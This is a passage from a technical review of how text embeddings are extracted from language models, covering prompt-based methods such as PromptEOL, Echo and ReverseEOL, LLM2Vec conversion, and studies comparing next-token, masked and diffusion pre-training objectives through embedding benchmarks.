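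These words cover only part of what an embedding contains. In a further test on LLM2Vec, the matches came mostly from nouns, adjectives and proper nouns, so the logit lens would be a poor way to look for changes in how a model handles grammar. Nie and colleagues also replaced each document's embedding with the scores of its top 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 tokens, which kept about 80% of the retrieval performance on four datasets. A person would normally inspect only the top five or ten.

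### The shift in the first principal component

To find where in the vectors the change occurs, Nie and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the unconverted embeddings. This gives a set of perpendicular directions $\mathbf{u}_1,\mathbf{u}_2,\dots$, ordered by how much of the vectors' total size lies along each. The part of an embedding along $\mathbf{u}_1$ is its first principal component. With $\mathbf{h}_i$ for the embedding of text $i$ before conversion and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_i$ for the one after, the average shift along direction $j$ is

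$$v_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\hat{\mathbf{h}}_i-\mathbf{h}_i)\cdot\mathbf{u}_j$$

The shift along $\mathbf{u}_1$ was much larger than the shifts along other directions. The component along $\mathbf{u}_1$ fell sharply in six of the eight embedders, including LLM2Vec. In GPT-Neo, this component contributed much more to the scores of uninformative tokens than to those of meaningful ones.

Nie and colleagues therefore suspected that the unconverted embeddings already pointed to the key words and that the first component hid them. They tested this by moving an unconverted embedding along $\mathbf{u}_1$ by roughly $v_1$ and leaving every other direction unchanged. The highest-scoring tokens for a sentence about a Canadian-American crime film then became words related to the film. The same adjustment worked on three other backbone and embedder pairs, though not equally well. This suggests that at least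 part of what conversion appears to add was already in the backbone.

A large component that all texts share also distorts cosine similarity. Suppose two unconverted embeddings are $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If conversion reduces the first number to 1 in both, the similarity falls to 0, although the second number, the only one that distinguishes the texts, has not changed. A linear probe would separate the two texts equally well before and after conversion. This may help explain why LLM2Vec improved Mistral-7B's retrieval so much more than its classification. Two checkpoints could also give very different raw similarities only because their shared components differ in size. Subtracting each checkpoint's average embedding before computing similarities would remove most of that effect.

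GritLM was an exception, with a small increase in the first component. Nie and colleagues suggest that this is because its training combined contrastive learning with next-token prediction, but they did not test this. LLaMA with a prompt and no training also did not fit the pattern, which they attribute to the poor quality of its embeddings.

Conversion may change more than this finding shows, because $v_j$ is an average and opposite movements cancel. If half the texts moved three units one way along $\mathbf{u}_{50}$ and half moved three units the other way, $v_{50}$ would be zero even though the arrangement had changed considerably. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting only the first component produces worse embeddings than existing methods do, so changes in the other directions must matter too.

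### One-word prompts

Extracting embeddings without training leaves the weights unchanged, but simple pooling gives poor results. *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on LLaMA-2-7B, using the hidden states from layer 27 instead of the last layer. The first column of scores averages seven sentence-similarity datasets, and the second averages 32 MTEB datasets.

| Method | Sentence similarity | MTEB selection |
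|---|---|---|
| Last token | 31.88 | – |
| Mean | 47.06 | – |
| One-word prompt (PromptEOL) | 74.88 | 44.57 |
| Repeated text (Echo) | 75.17 | 47.28 |
| PromptEOL with reversal (ReverseEOL) | 78.69 | 49.91 |

The last token's hidden state serves mainly to predict what comes next, which could be a comma or the start of an unrelated sentence. *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced PromptEOL, which places the text in the template *This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "*. The natural continuation is now a word that summarises the text, and the hidden state at the final quotation mark becomes the embedding. According to *Token Prepending* (2024), the phrase "in one word" stops the model from starting a longer explanation.

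The one-word limit comes from work on BERT. *Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier template in which BERT fills a gap after "means", and the hidden state at the gap serves as the embedding. A full stop after the gap implies that only one word is missing. In *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, a small change that removed this limit cut BERT's correlation with human similarity judgements from 73.44 to 33.89 on a scale of 100. However, *Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models* (2024) found that in generative models the limit helps mainly when researchers use the raw embeddings directly, and does not consistently help after fine-tuning.

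PromptEOL only partly overcomes the limits of causal attention. The final quotation mark can attend to every word, but the hidden states of earlier words still contain no information from later ones.

### Repeated and reversed text

*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the remaining problem with the sentence "She loves summer but dislikes the heat". Under causal attention, its first three words have the same hidden states as in "She loves summer for the warm evenings". Averaging over all the words therefore makes the two sentences look more alike than they are.

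The Echo embeddings method gives the model the text twice and averages only the hidden states of the second copy. The second "She" can attend to "heat" in the first copy, so even the earliest words can reflect the whole sentence while the causal mask stays in place. A prompt such as "Rewrite the following paragraph" encourages the model to use the first copy when it processes the second.

For the 2025 version of the paper, Springer and colleagues built a test set in which the decisive difference between sentences came early in some cases and late in others. On the full set, neither the mean nor the last token of a single copy of the text did better than chance, while Echo, which processes the text twice, handled both kinds. On the 56 English MTEB datasets, Mistral-7B scored 42.38 with the plain mean, 43.69 with PromptEOL and 48.64 with Echo. Echo needs mean pooling, since its score fell to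 31.55 with the last token. Echo also roughly doubles the computation, but cutting the text to half its length removed the extra computation and gave a similar score of 49.02.

Springer and colleagues conclude that Echo performs about as well as unsupervised LLM2Vec, for which they list a score of 49.43. However, that score matches what BehnamGhader and colleagues reported after MNTP alone, and adding SimCSE raised it to 56.80. Echo therefore scores close to LLM2Vec after its first two steps, but about eight points below the full method.

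ReverseEOL gives the model the text once in its normal order and once with the order of the words reversed. "The little dog is chasing a cat" becomes "cat a chasing is dog little The", so "is" can attend to "chasing" and "cat" instead of "little" and "dog". The second prompt tells the model that the sentence is reversed, and the embedding is the average of the two results:

$$\mathbf{e}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbf{e}_{\text{forward}}+\mathbf{e}_{\text{reversed}}\big)$$

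On sentence similarity, the forward vector scored 74.88 and the reversed vector 71.30, but their average scored 78.69. Some of the improvement comes from having any second word order. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the words at random instead of reversing them, the average still reached 76.74, about half of the gain. Retrieval, which involves longer texts, was among the task types that gained most, rising from 26.92 to 34.15.

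Backwards sentences are rare in ordinary training text, so when a diagnostic uses reversal, a difference between two checkpoints could come from how well each handles unusual input. Comparing the checkpoints on the forward vectors and on the reversed vectors separately would help to detect this.

Scores from these methods also don't reliably reflect a model's general ability. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model scored best with ReverseEOL. So a lower score after a stage of training would not by itself show that the model had become worse at representing text.

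### What the wording of a prompt adds

Changing the prompt changes the vector even though the weights stay the same. Tao and colleagues list two variants of PromptEOL that keep its one-word ending. Pretended Chain of Thought begins with "After thinking step by step", and Knowledge Enhancement first states that a sentence's main subjects and actions usually capture its essence. In tests by Lin and colleagues, these additions raised LLaMA-2-7B's sentence-similarity score from 74.88 to 77.23 and 77.14, respectively.

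The vectors changed less than one might expect from the scores. Linear CKA, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same texts, was above 0.9 for every pair of the three prompts. Lin and colleagues also compared the ten most likely next tokens. PromptEOL shared 76.3% of them with Pretended Chain of Thought and 68.6% with Knowledge Enhancement, but only 48.2% with its reversed version. A two-point difference between checkpoints is therefore no larger than rewording a prompt can produce. Any comparison that relies on prompts should use several and report the spread. Echo has an advantage here, because Springer and colleagues found that its scores varied much less with wording than PromptEOL's did.

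Prompts that match the task do not reliably produce more informative vectors. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, fitted linear probes to embeddings from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on tasks such as detecting toxic comments and identifying news topics. They compared embeddings of the text alone with embeddings made using 25 prompts, including some written for other tasks and some made of random words. The prompts changed the probes' accuracy, but the matching ones had no consistent advantage. On the toxicity and film-review datasets, every kind of prompt made GPT-2's embeddings worse, while even random words generally improved BERT's.

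These models were small and had no instruction tuning, and embedders trained to use instructions can behave differently. Nie and colleagues gave the supervised LLM2Vec model three sentences: one about enjoying a film, one about not enjoying it, and one about having a great time at the cinema. Without an instruction, the embeddings aligned mainly with words such as "movie", and the first two sentences were more similar to each other (0.821) than the two positive sentences were (0.718). With an instruction to classify emotions, the positive sentences aligned with "joy" and the negative one with "sad". The two positive sentences then became slightly more similar (0.829) than the first two (0.814).

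So an instruction can determine which aspect of a text dominates the embedding. An instruction-tuned model's embeddings may differ from a base model's simply because it follows "in one word" better, so comparing the two models' raw hidden states without a prompt is a useful control.

### Light and heavy contrastive training

Training makes the vectors much better for search, and the question is how much of the backbone survives it. In *LLM2Vec-Gen*, BehnamGhader and colleagues compared Echo with both versions of LLM2Vec on Qwen3-8B, using the newer English MTEB:

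| Method | Retrieval | Classification | Average of 41 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo, no training | 6.8 | 74.2 | 41.8 |
| Unsupervised LLM2Vec | 42.7 | 72.5 | 56.8 |
| Supervised LLM2Vec | 55.2 | 79.4 | 65.7 |

As with Mistral-7B, the conversion matters far more for retrieval than for classification, where Echo even scores higher than unsupervised LLM2Vec.

Supervised training data can influence the results as much as the backbone does. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) built an embedder called E5-Mistral by training Mistral-7B on about 1.8 million examples, some from public datasets and some written by GPT models. In a smaller experiment, the standard version scored 64.5 on MTEB. The score was 1.6 points lower with LLaMA-2-7B as the backbone, and 1.8 points lower when Mistral was trained only on MS MARCO, a collection of web searches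 with relevant passages. Leaving out the task instructions lowered the standard version's score by 4.2 points.

Nie and colleagues give a small example of how training data affects similarity scores. They compared two SGPT models with the same backbone on "I like apples" and "I dislike apples". The model trained on sentence pairs labelled for whether one implies the other gave a similarity of 0.419. The model trained on MS MARCO, a search dataset, gave 0.816, since a search for one opinion might well return the other. Judging by the checkpoint names, the training methods also differed slightly, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

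BehnamGhader and colleagues argue that contrastive training on labelled pairs moves texts into a new space and discards the model's output semantics, meaning the content of the answers it would give. For example, a question about where polar bears live should match a passage about the Arctic. Labelled training teaches the model which questions and passages belong together, even though it could already have produced the answer. They expect SimCSE to discard less of this content.

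Their evidence for this is indirect. LLM2Vec-Gen freezes the backbone and trains ten extra tokens, placed after a question, to predict the embedding that another embedder, the teacher, gives the model's own answer. With unsupervised LLM2Vec as the teacher, Qwen3-8B scored 61.9, above the teacher's 56.8. With supervised LLM2Vec, it scored 63.8, below the teacher's 65.7. BehnamGhader and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a mismatch between the frozen model and vectors trained to reflect relevance, but a stronger teacher may simply leave less room for improvement. A direct test would compare the backbone's arrangement of answers before and after each kind of training.

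The logit-lens results suggest that the vectors keep some connection to the backbone, so "new space" is too strong if it means that none remains. Most of the embedders that Nie and colleagues studied had supervised contrastive training, yet the original output layer still turned their vectors into sensible words. Those words mostly described the input, however. Supervised training could preserve a model's representation of a text's topic but lose information about the model's likely response to it, which a diagnostic for changes in behaviour would need.

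An older result also seems to suggest that contrastive training changes little. Wang and colleagues tested whether it helps to add a stage of contrastive pre-training, on loosely matched text pairs, before the supervised stage. For the encoder XLM-R, this raised the MTEB average from 58.0 to 63.7. For Mistral-7B, 10,000 steps raised the average only from 66.6 to 66.7 and left the retrieval score at 56.9. They conclude that next-token pre-training had already given Mistral good text representations, which needed only light fine-tuning to become useful embeddings.

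This result and the argument about a new space can both be correct, because the result concerns the quality of the vectors and the argument concerns their arrangement. Both Mistral versions also went through the same supervised training afterwards, which could have hidden any earlier difference. Springer and colleagues saw a similar effect with Echo, whose lead over ordinary embeddings shrank from 6.3 points without training to 0.7 after supervised training. Equal scores after heavy training are therefore weak evidence that two models were alike before it.

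### Choosing an extraction method

No single method suits every comparison. The training costs below are for models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Method | What it alters | Cost | Diagnostic question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | Nothing in the model; averages its hidden states | One pass through the model | What information can a linear probe find before and after training? |
| Raw last token | Nothing in the model; keeps one hidden state | One pass | Has the model's state just before its next prediction changed? |
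| PromptEOL | Adds a prompt around the text | One pass with a slightly longer input | Does the model now summarise a text with different words? |
| Echo | Repeats the text and adds a prompt | About twice the computation, or half the text length | Do differences remain when early words can reflect later ones? |
| ReverseEOL | Adds a prompt and a second, reversed input | Two passes | Does a difference found with PromptEOL depend on word order? |
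| Unsupervised LLM2Vec | Attention mask and weights | About five hours on one A100 GPU | Has training changed how well the model works as an embedder without labelled data? |
| Supervised contrastive training | Weights, and sometimes the mask | Labelled pairs; 18 hours on 32 V100 GPUs for E5-Mistral | Does the choice of checkpoint matter for a finished search system? |

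## Experiments that vary the pre-training objective

If embeddings can show what training did to a model, they should differ between models that learned different tasks in pre-training. Some researchers have tested this by training models from scratch on the same text but different tasks. Because that is expensive, others have compared existing models that share an ancestor. One group has tried to infer a company's undisclosed training recipe from its model's hidden states. Comparing existing models leaves more alternative explanations open than training from scratch does, and inferring a recipe leaves even more.

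### Next-token prediction, masked language modelling and masked diffusion

A pre-training objective is the prediction task that defines a model's loss. For a text $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ tokens, the three objectives in these studies are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}=-\sum_{i\in H}\log p(x_i\mid\tilde{\mathbf{x}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in H_t}\log p(x_i\mid\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t)\Big]$$

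Next-token prediction uses causal attention and predicts every token from the ones before it. Masked language modelling, BERT's objective, hides a fixed share of the tokens, usually between 15% and 50%. $H$ is the set of hidden positions, and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ is the text with the tokens at those positions hidden. Attention is bidirectional, so the model can use the text on both sides of a hidden token. Unlike in MNTP, the model predicts each hidden token from that token's own position.

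Masked diffusion also hides tokens and uses bidirectional attention, but the share of hidden tokens, $t$, varies at random between 0 and 1. Because training includes texts that are almost entirely hidden, the model can generate text by starting from a sequence in which every token is hidden and filling the tokens in over several steps.

The objectives differ in how many predictions the model learns from in each text. For a text of 1,000 tokens, next-token prediction provides about 1,000, masked language modelling provides 400 if it hides 40% of the tokens, and masked diffusion provides 500 on average. The factor $1/t$ keeps the total weight in the diffusion loss about the same however many tokens are masked. At $t=0.1$ about 100 tokens count ten times each, and at $t=0.9$ about 900 tokens count 1.1 times each. Next-token prediction therefore provides the most training signal per text, but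 each prediction uses only the preceding tokens as context.

### Models trained from scratch on the same text

*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) compares next-token prediction with masked language modelling at 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters. The standard run used 100 billion tokens of English web text from the FineWeb-Edu dataset, and every model saw the same texts in the same order. The study trained 38 models, including versions trained with 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the tokens hidden.

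They then fine-tuned each model separately on datasets of four kinds: sentence classification, named-entity recognition, finding answers in a passage, and retrieval. Fine-tuning lasted at most 1,000 steps and changed the whole model, so these are not scores for frozen embeddings. The retrieval test comes closest to an embedder, because it used mean pooling and the InfoNCE loss. For every model and dataset, the researchers tried six learning rates with five random seeds each and reported the average at the best rate. The masked models in this table hid 40% of the tokens:

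| Parameters | Objective | Classification | Named entities | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210M | Next-token | 82.80 | 92.18 | 39.26 | 72.83 |
| 210M | Masked | 84.89 | 92.13 | 49.43 | 75.78 |
| 610M | Next-token | 83.58 | 92.69 | 42.09 | 76.20 |
| 610M | Masked | 87.00 | 92.21 | 62.77 | 79.55 |
| 1B | Next-token | 82.68 | 92.46 | 44.48 | 78.68 |
| 1B | Masked | 88.23 | 92.51 | 70.28 | 79.95 |

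Masked models did better on every task except named-entity recognition, where the two objectives performed about equally. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that this is because recognising a name depends less on the wider context. As the models grew, the gap narrowed from 3.0 points to 1.3 in retrieval but widened from 2.1 to 5.6 in classification.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. At 610 million parameters, the masked model was 0.3 points ahead on judging the sentiment of film reviews, but 7.1 points ahead on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. In question answering, the next-token model scored 69 on the standard SQuAD dataset and the masked model scored 78. On ReCoRD, a harder dataset, the next-token model scored 0.4 and the masked model scored 40. ReCoRD accounts for most of the 20-point gap in the question-answering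 average.

The size of the effect also depends on the masking rate, the share of tokens hidden during training. At 610 million parameters, the next-token model scored 76.2 on retrieval, while masked models scored between 77.0 at a 20% masking rate and 79.6 at 50%. The best rate for question answering was 20%, so no single masking rate gives a fair measure of the masked objective.

All the models were fine-tuned with bidirectional attention, including those that had only used causal attention before, and there was no MNTP step to prepare them. Some of the next-token models' deficit may therefore come from the sudden removal of the causal mask rather than from what they learned in pre-training. *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (2022) supports this concern, because its fine-tuning experiments gave poor results whenever the type of attention changed between pre-training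 and fine-tuning. Repeating the comparison with the causal mask left in place would show how much of the gap comes from removing it.

### Causal training followed by masked training

Next-token prediction has an advantage early in training. After 2,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, the 610-million-parameter next-token model scored 47.8 on retrieval and the masked model scored 30.6. At 20,000 steps they were almost level, and by 40,000 the masked model was 3.2 points ahead. The early lead is consistent with next-token prediction learning from every token, while masked prediction learns only from the masked ones.

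Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues therefore tried using one objective after the other. These are the results for 610 million parameters and a fixed total of 42,000 steps:

| Next-token steps, then masked steps | Classification | Named entities | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 42,000 | 87.00 | 92.21 | 62.77 | 79.55 |
| 10,000 + 32,000 | 87.85 | 93.07 | 67.77 | 79.88 |
| 21,000 + 21,000 | 87.58 | 92.89 | 59.51 | 79.67 |
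| 32,000 + 10,000 | 87.06 | 92.92 | 61.41 | 79.79 |
| 42,000 + 0 | 83.58 | 92.69 | 42.09 | 76.20 |

Spending about a quarter of the steps on next-token prediction gave the best score in every column, although the differences in retrieval among the four models with any masked training are too small to matter. The benefit for retrieval was much clearer with only 12,000 steps in total, where an even split between the two objectives scored 75.2, against 69.9 for masked training alone.

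They also took finished 610-million-parameter models of both kinds and gave each 22,000 more steps of masked training. The model that began with next-token prediction ended slightly ahead on three kinds of task and one point behind on question answering. This is a reason for caution in using scores as a diagnostic, because the two models had trained on different objectives for 100 billion tokens, yet after the same further training they scored within about a point of each other on all four kinds of task.

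Shorter further training narrowed the gap more on some tasks than on others. After 2,000 steps of masked training, the next-token model had made up about 70% of its original deficit in retrieval but only 28% in question answering. An intermediate amount of masked training could therefore make two models look similar on one benchmark and very different on another.

### Ettin's paired encoders and decoders

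*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with far more data. Its Ettin models come in pairs at six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair has an encoder trained by masked language modelling and a decoder trained by next-token prediction, with the same architecture and data. Most of the models were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, but the 1-billion-parameter pair was trained on only about 667 billion because computing power was limited.

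The researchers then trained each finished model on the other objective for another 50 billion tokens, or a third as many for the largest pair. For the decoders, they used MNTP, as in LLM2Vec. The table shows the decoder before and after this step, next to the encoder. Retrieval is nDCG@10 on MS MARCO after fine-tuning, and classification is accuracy on MNLI.

| Parameters | Retrieval: encoder | Decoder | Decoder after MNTP | MNLI: encoder | Decoder | Decoder after MNTP |
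|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 30.93 | 29.11 | 31.01 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| 32M | 35.13 | 32.93 | 34.66 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 |
| 68M | 38.17 | 36.12 | 37.87 | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| 150M | 39.97 | 37.71 | 39.49 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| 400M | 42.24 | 39.93 | 41.44 | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 |
| 1B | 43.35 | 41.70 | 43.24 | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 |

The encoders outscored the decoders at every size, by 1.7 to 2.3 points in retrieval and 1.9 to 3.6 points on MNLI. On MNLI, the 400-million-parameter encoder also outscored the 1-billion-parameter decoder.

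Weller and colleagues conclude that continued training cannot make up for starting with the wrong objective. This fits the MNLI results, where MNTP recovered almost nothing and slightly hurt the two largest decoders. In retrieval, however, MNTP closed 65% to 93% of the gap at five of the sizes, and all of it at 17 million parameters. The remaining difference at 1 billion parameters is 0.1 points, which is probably too small to be meaningful.

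Training in the opposite direction had a matching effect. When the 400-million-parameter encoder switched to next-token prediction, its retrieval score fell from 42.24 to 39.69, slightly below the decoder's. Its MNLI score fell from 91.3 to 89.4 but stayed above the decoder's 88.2. The retrieval score thus mostly reflected the latest objective, while the MNLI score kept some of the benefit of the first. However, the attention mask could explain part of the change in retrieval. If each model was tested with the mask from its latest training, the switch changed which tokens the model could use as well as what it had learned.

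The conversion in Ettin was also much longer than LLM2Vec's. Weller and colleagues' estimate of around 10 billion tokens for LLM2Vec's training must be far too high. LLM2Vec's MNTP step used 32,000 passages, which would need to average more than 300,000 tokens each to reach that total. The weak recovery on MNLI is therefore unlikely to be due to stopping sooner than LLM2Vec does.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a converted decoder can match an encoder. Weller and colleagues attribute the better results of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues to that study's training on only 100 billion tokens, which favours an objective that lets the model learn from every token. The retrieval scores in the smaller study fit this explanation, since the advantage of mixing objectives fell from 5.3 points at 12,000 steps to 0.3 at 42,000. But the advantage did not shrink in classification, and it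 grew in question answering.

The relative length of the second stage may also matter. In the smaller study, the 22,000 masked steps covered about 52 billion tokens, half as many as the pre-training before them. Ettin's 50 billion tokens were 2.5% of its pre-training. The studies also masked different shares of the tokens in this stage, 40% in the smaller study and 15% in Ettin. Settling the question would require an experiment that changed only the amount of pre-training.

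Beyond benchmark scores, Weller and colleagues also compared how the models predicted pronouns in sentences about occupations, half with a stereotypically male answer and half with a stereotypically female one. The encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than the decoders, although both kinds favoured male pronouns over female ones. Some of the difference may come from the test method, because the encoders filled in a blank, whereas the decoders' answers came from comparing the probabilities of whole sentences.

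### Separating the objective from the attention mask

In both studies, the next-token and masked models differ in their attention as well as in what they predict. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, isolated the prediction task by training BERT models that all used bidirectional attention. The models had the same architecture and learned from the same 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, but their objectives ranged from sensible to meaningless:

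- recovering hidden words, as in ordinary masked language modelling;
- detecting words that had been shuffled or replaced;
- predicting only the first character of a hidden word;
- adding up the numerical codes of a hidden word's characters and predicting the remainder after division by five;
- predicting a random label for each hidden word.

The character codes for "cat" are 99, 97 and 116, which add up to 312, so the answer to the fourth task is 2. There is little reason to expect this task to teach a model much about language. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI, the ordinary masked model averaged 79.8, the remainder model 75.2 and the random-label model 56.4.

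The researchers also trained small neural networks on frozen vectors to detect properties such as a verb's tense. These classifiers could find information that a linear probe would miss. They detected tense with 88.7% accuracy from the remainder model's vectors and 88.5% from the ordinary model's. For whether the subject was singular or plural, accuracy was 89.1% and 87.4%. But the ordinary model's vectors were clearly better for detecting a noun or verb that did not belong, with 61.7% accuracy against 54.0%.

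Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the data and the size of a model may matter more than its objective. Probes for basic grammar can also miss differences between models, since two models may give the same results on tense and number after very different training. A study should therefore include at least one harder probe before it concludes that a training stage changed nothing.

*On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (2022) also separates the effect of attention from that of the prediction task. It compares models with causal attention, full bidirectional attention, and a mixed pattern in which only the first part of a text has bidirectional attention. After fine-tuning, the fully bidirectional masked models did best and the fully causal models did worst. For models with causal attention, also training them to fill gaps using context on both sides made no clear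 difference. Bidirectional context seemed to help only when the model also had bidirectional attention. At least in these experiments, attention was an important part of the advantage that masked training usually brings.

### The same fine-tuning for every model

Comparing existing models takes less compute than training new ones, but published embedders usually differ in both pre-training and fine-tuning. In *NeoBERT*, Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in fine-tuning by giving their new encoder, NeoBERT, and nine other encoders the same contrastive training, with the same data, loss and instructions. They stopped at 2,000 steps because further training brought little improvement. NeoBERT then averaged 51.3 on the English part of MTEB, ahead of the large versions of BERT (49.1), RoBERTa (48.9) and ModernBERT (46.9).

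This design shows that NeoBERT's lead did not come from a better fine-tuning recipe, but it doesn't show which part of pre-training was responsible, because NeoBERT also has a different architecture and size and was trained on more recent data. Le Breton and colleagues therefore trained ten versions from scratch, starting with one close to BERT and changing a few features at a time. The largest gains in GLUE score came from using a larger and more varied dataset (3.6%) and doubling the model's size (2.9%). Raising the masking rate from 15% to 20% and hiding tokens in a simpler way together lowered the score by 0.7%. These tests used GLUE and did not evaluate embeddings, so the same changes could affect MTEB scores differently.

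Identical fine-tuning can also suit some models better than others. DeBERTaV3-large had the highest GLUE score in their comparison, 91.4, but scored only 27.1 on MTEB after the contrastive training. Its pre-training may have given it vectors that are hard to turn into embeddings, or the fine-tuning recipe may not have worked on it. Weller and colleagues successfully trained a related model, DeBERTa-v2, on retrieval only after they lowered the learning rate and lengthened the warm-up.

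ModernBERT scored below BERT at both the base and large sizes in the NeoBERT comparison. Weller and colleagues found the opposite order at both sizes when they tuned the learning rate for each model and used a newer version of MTEB. The studies also differ in other ways, including their fine-tuning data, so the learning rate may not be the reason. Still, fine-tuning every model with the same recipe is not enough to establish which backbone is better. A matched comparison should try several learning rates for each checkpoint and check whether the ranking holds.

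### A diffusion model built from Qwen2.5

Masked diffusion lets researchers compare objectives in a large model without training one from scratch. The developers of Dream-7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on next-token prediction, and trained them with diffusion on another 580 billion tokens. In *Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned the instruction-tuned version of Dream into an embedder called DiffEmbed. They hypothesized that large-scale training with bidirectional attention would help a model represent long and complex documents.

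Zhang and colleagues trained DiffEmbed and several ordinary language models contrastively on the same 16,000 examples and tested them on LongEmbed, a benchmark for retrieving long documents. Some of its tasks involve a passkey or an isolated fact hidden in a long text, while others use real documents, such as stories and meeting transcripts. They also tested versions with LLM2Vec's MNTP step, but left out SimCSE in the main comparison.

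| Backbone | Contrastive training only | With MNTP first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.3 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 55.9 |
| Dream-7B (DiffEmbed) | 62.2 | – |

The 36.3 for Llama-3 is the mean of its eight individual scores. The paper gives an average of 32.3, which appears to be a misprint.

Zhang and colleagues report that DiffEmbed outperforms the embedder based on an ordinary language model by 20% on long documents. The difference is actually 20 points, and it is measured against Llama-3 after MNTP, by far the weakest of the three alternatives. DiffEmbed's lead over the other two, also with MNTP, is less than a third as large, at 6.3 points over Qwen2.5 and 3.6 points over Mistral.

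Qwen2.5 is the most informative comparison because Dream's training started from its weights. DiffEmbed's lead over Qwen2.5 was largest in finding an isolated fact in texts of up to 4,096 tokens, where its accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 72.4% for Qwen2.5. Both scored 20.0% on longer texts, which exceeded the length used in contrastive training. DiffEmbed also did better on all four tasks with real documents, by 5.6 to 9.1 points.

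These results fit the hypothesis, but the extra 580 billion tokens of training could also explain them. Zhang and colleagues argue that this training mainly taught the model to generate by diffusion and added little knowledge, since Qwen2.5 had already seen several trillion tokens. That is plausible, but the text included code and mathematics, and it may have improved the model in ways unrelated to the objective. Training Qwen2.5 on the same 580 billion tokens with next-token prediction would separate the effect of the objective from that of the extra text.

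The models also differ in post-training. Zhang and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned versions of Dream and Qwen2.5, which were tuned separately after the two lines split, so neither model was trained directly from the other. Comparing the base version of Qwen2.5 with Dream before its instruction tuning would remove this difference.

The results on BRIGHT, the benchmark for retrieval that needs reasoning, also depend on which model DiffEmbed is compared with. After training on about 10,000 examples written for this kind of retrieval, DiffEmbed averaged 33.2 on BRIGHT's mathematics and coding tasks. That is 8.6 points above Llama-3 with MNTP but only 2.6 above Qwen2.5 without it. The whole lead over Qwen2.5 came from two tasks about theorems. The two models were level on competition mathematics, and Qwen2.5 was 2 points ahead on programming problems.

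To test how much DiffEmbed relies on later context, Zhang and colleagues switched it to causal attention at test time. Its score for finding questions that use the same theorem fell from 48.3 to 0.7. The score for Mistral, which they had also trained with bidirectional attention, fell from 33.7 to 9.6. They take DiffEmbed's larger drop as a sign that it depends more on context from both sides. However, a sudden change of mask can disrupt a model whether or not the missing context was useful, as happens when LLM2Vec removes LLaMA's causal mask. On programming problems, the switch even raised Mistral's score from 20.7 to 34.9. Training a second version of each embedder with causal attention would be a better test.

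### The Mistral anomaly

Removing the causal mask improved Mistral-7B's embeddings without any training and left its hidden states almost unchanged. To measure the change for each token $i$ and layer $l$, BehnamGhader and colleagues computed

$$s_{l,i}=\cos\big(\mathbf{h}^{\text{causal}}_{l,i},\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{bidirectional}}_{l,i}\big)$$

The values were high for Mistral at every layer and position, and low almost everywhere for LLaMA-2-7B and Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B. The results were similar for other paragraphs and other versions of Mistral-7B. Those versions share their pre-training, so the cause is probably pre-training and not a particular round of instruction tuning.

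BehnamGhader and colleagues took this as a sign that Mistral had some bidirectional pre-training, such as prefix language modelling, in which the model attends in both directions over the opening of a text and predicts the rest one token at a time. Such training would explain why Mistral works with a mask that disrupts other models, but the cosine test is weaker evidence for it than it may seem.

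The main weakness of the cosine test is that high similarity means the hidden states barely changed, whereas making full use of later tokens should change them. A model that gave later tokens almost no weight would pass perfectly. Mistral must make some use of them, because its scores improved and it passed the test with shared sentence openings. These two results are better evidence of useful bidirectional attention than the cosine values.

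Cosine similarity can also stay high despite a real change if the hidden states share a large component, like the one Nie and colleagues found in several models' embeddings. Subtracting the average hidden state first would show whether such a component causes Mistral's high values.

The comparison group was also small. Sheared-LLaMA is a pruned version of LLaMA-2, so the two models that contrast with Mistral in the cosine test are closely related. The test shows that Mistral differs from LLaMA-2, but not that it differs from causal models in general. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, MNTP raised Llama-3's score on BRIGHT but lowered those of Mistral and Qwen2.5, and the same happened on a benchmark for following instructions in retrieval. Mistral may therefore be less unusual in not needing MNTP before contrastive training than the LLM2Vec experiments suggested. On long documents, however,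 MNTP raised Mistral's score by 5.8 points, so its pre-training, whatever it involved, had not fully prepared it to use context from both sides.

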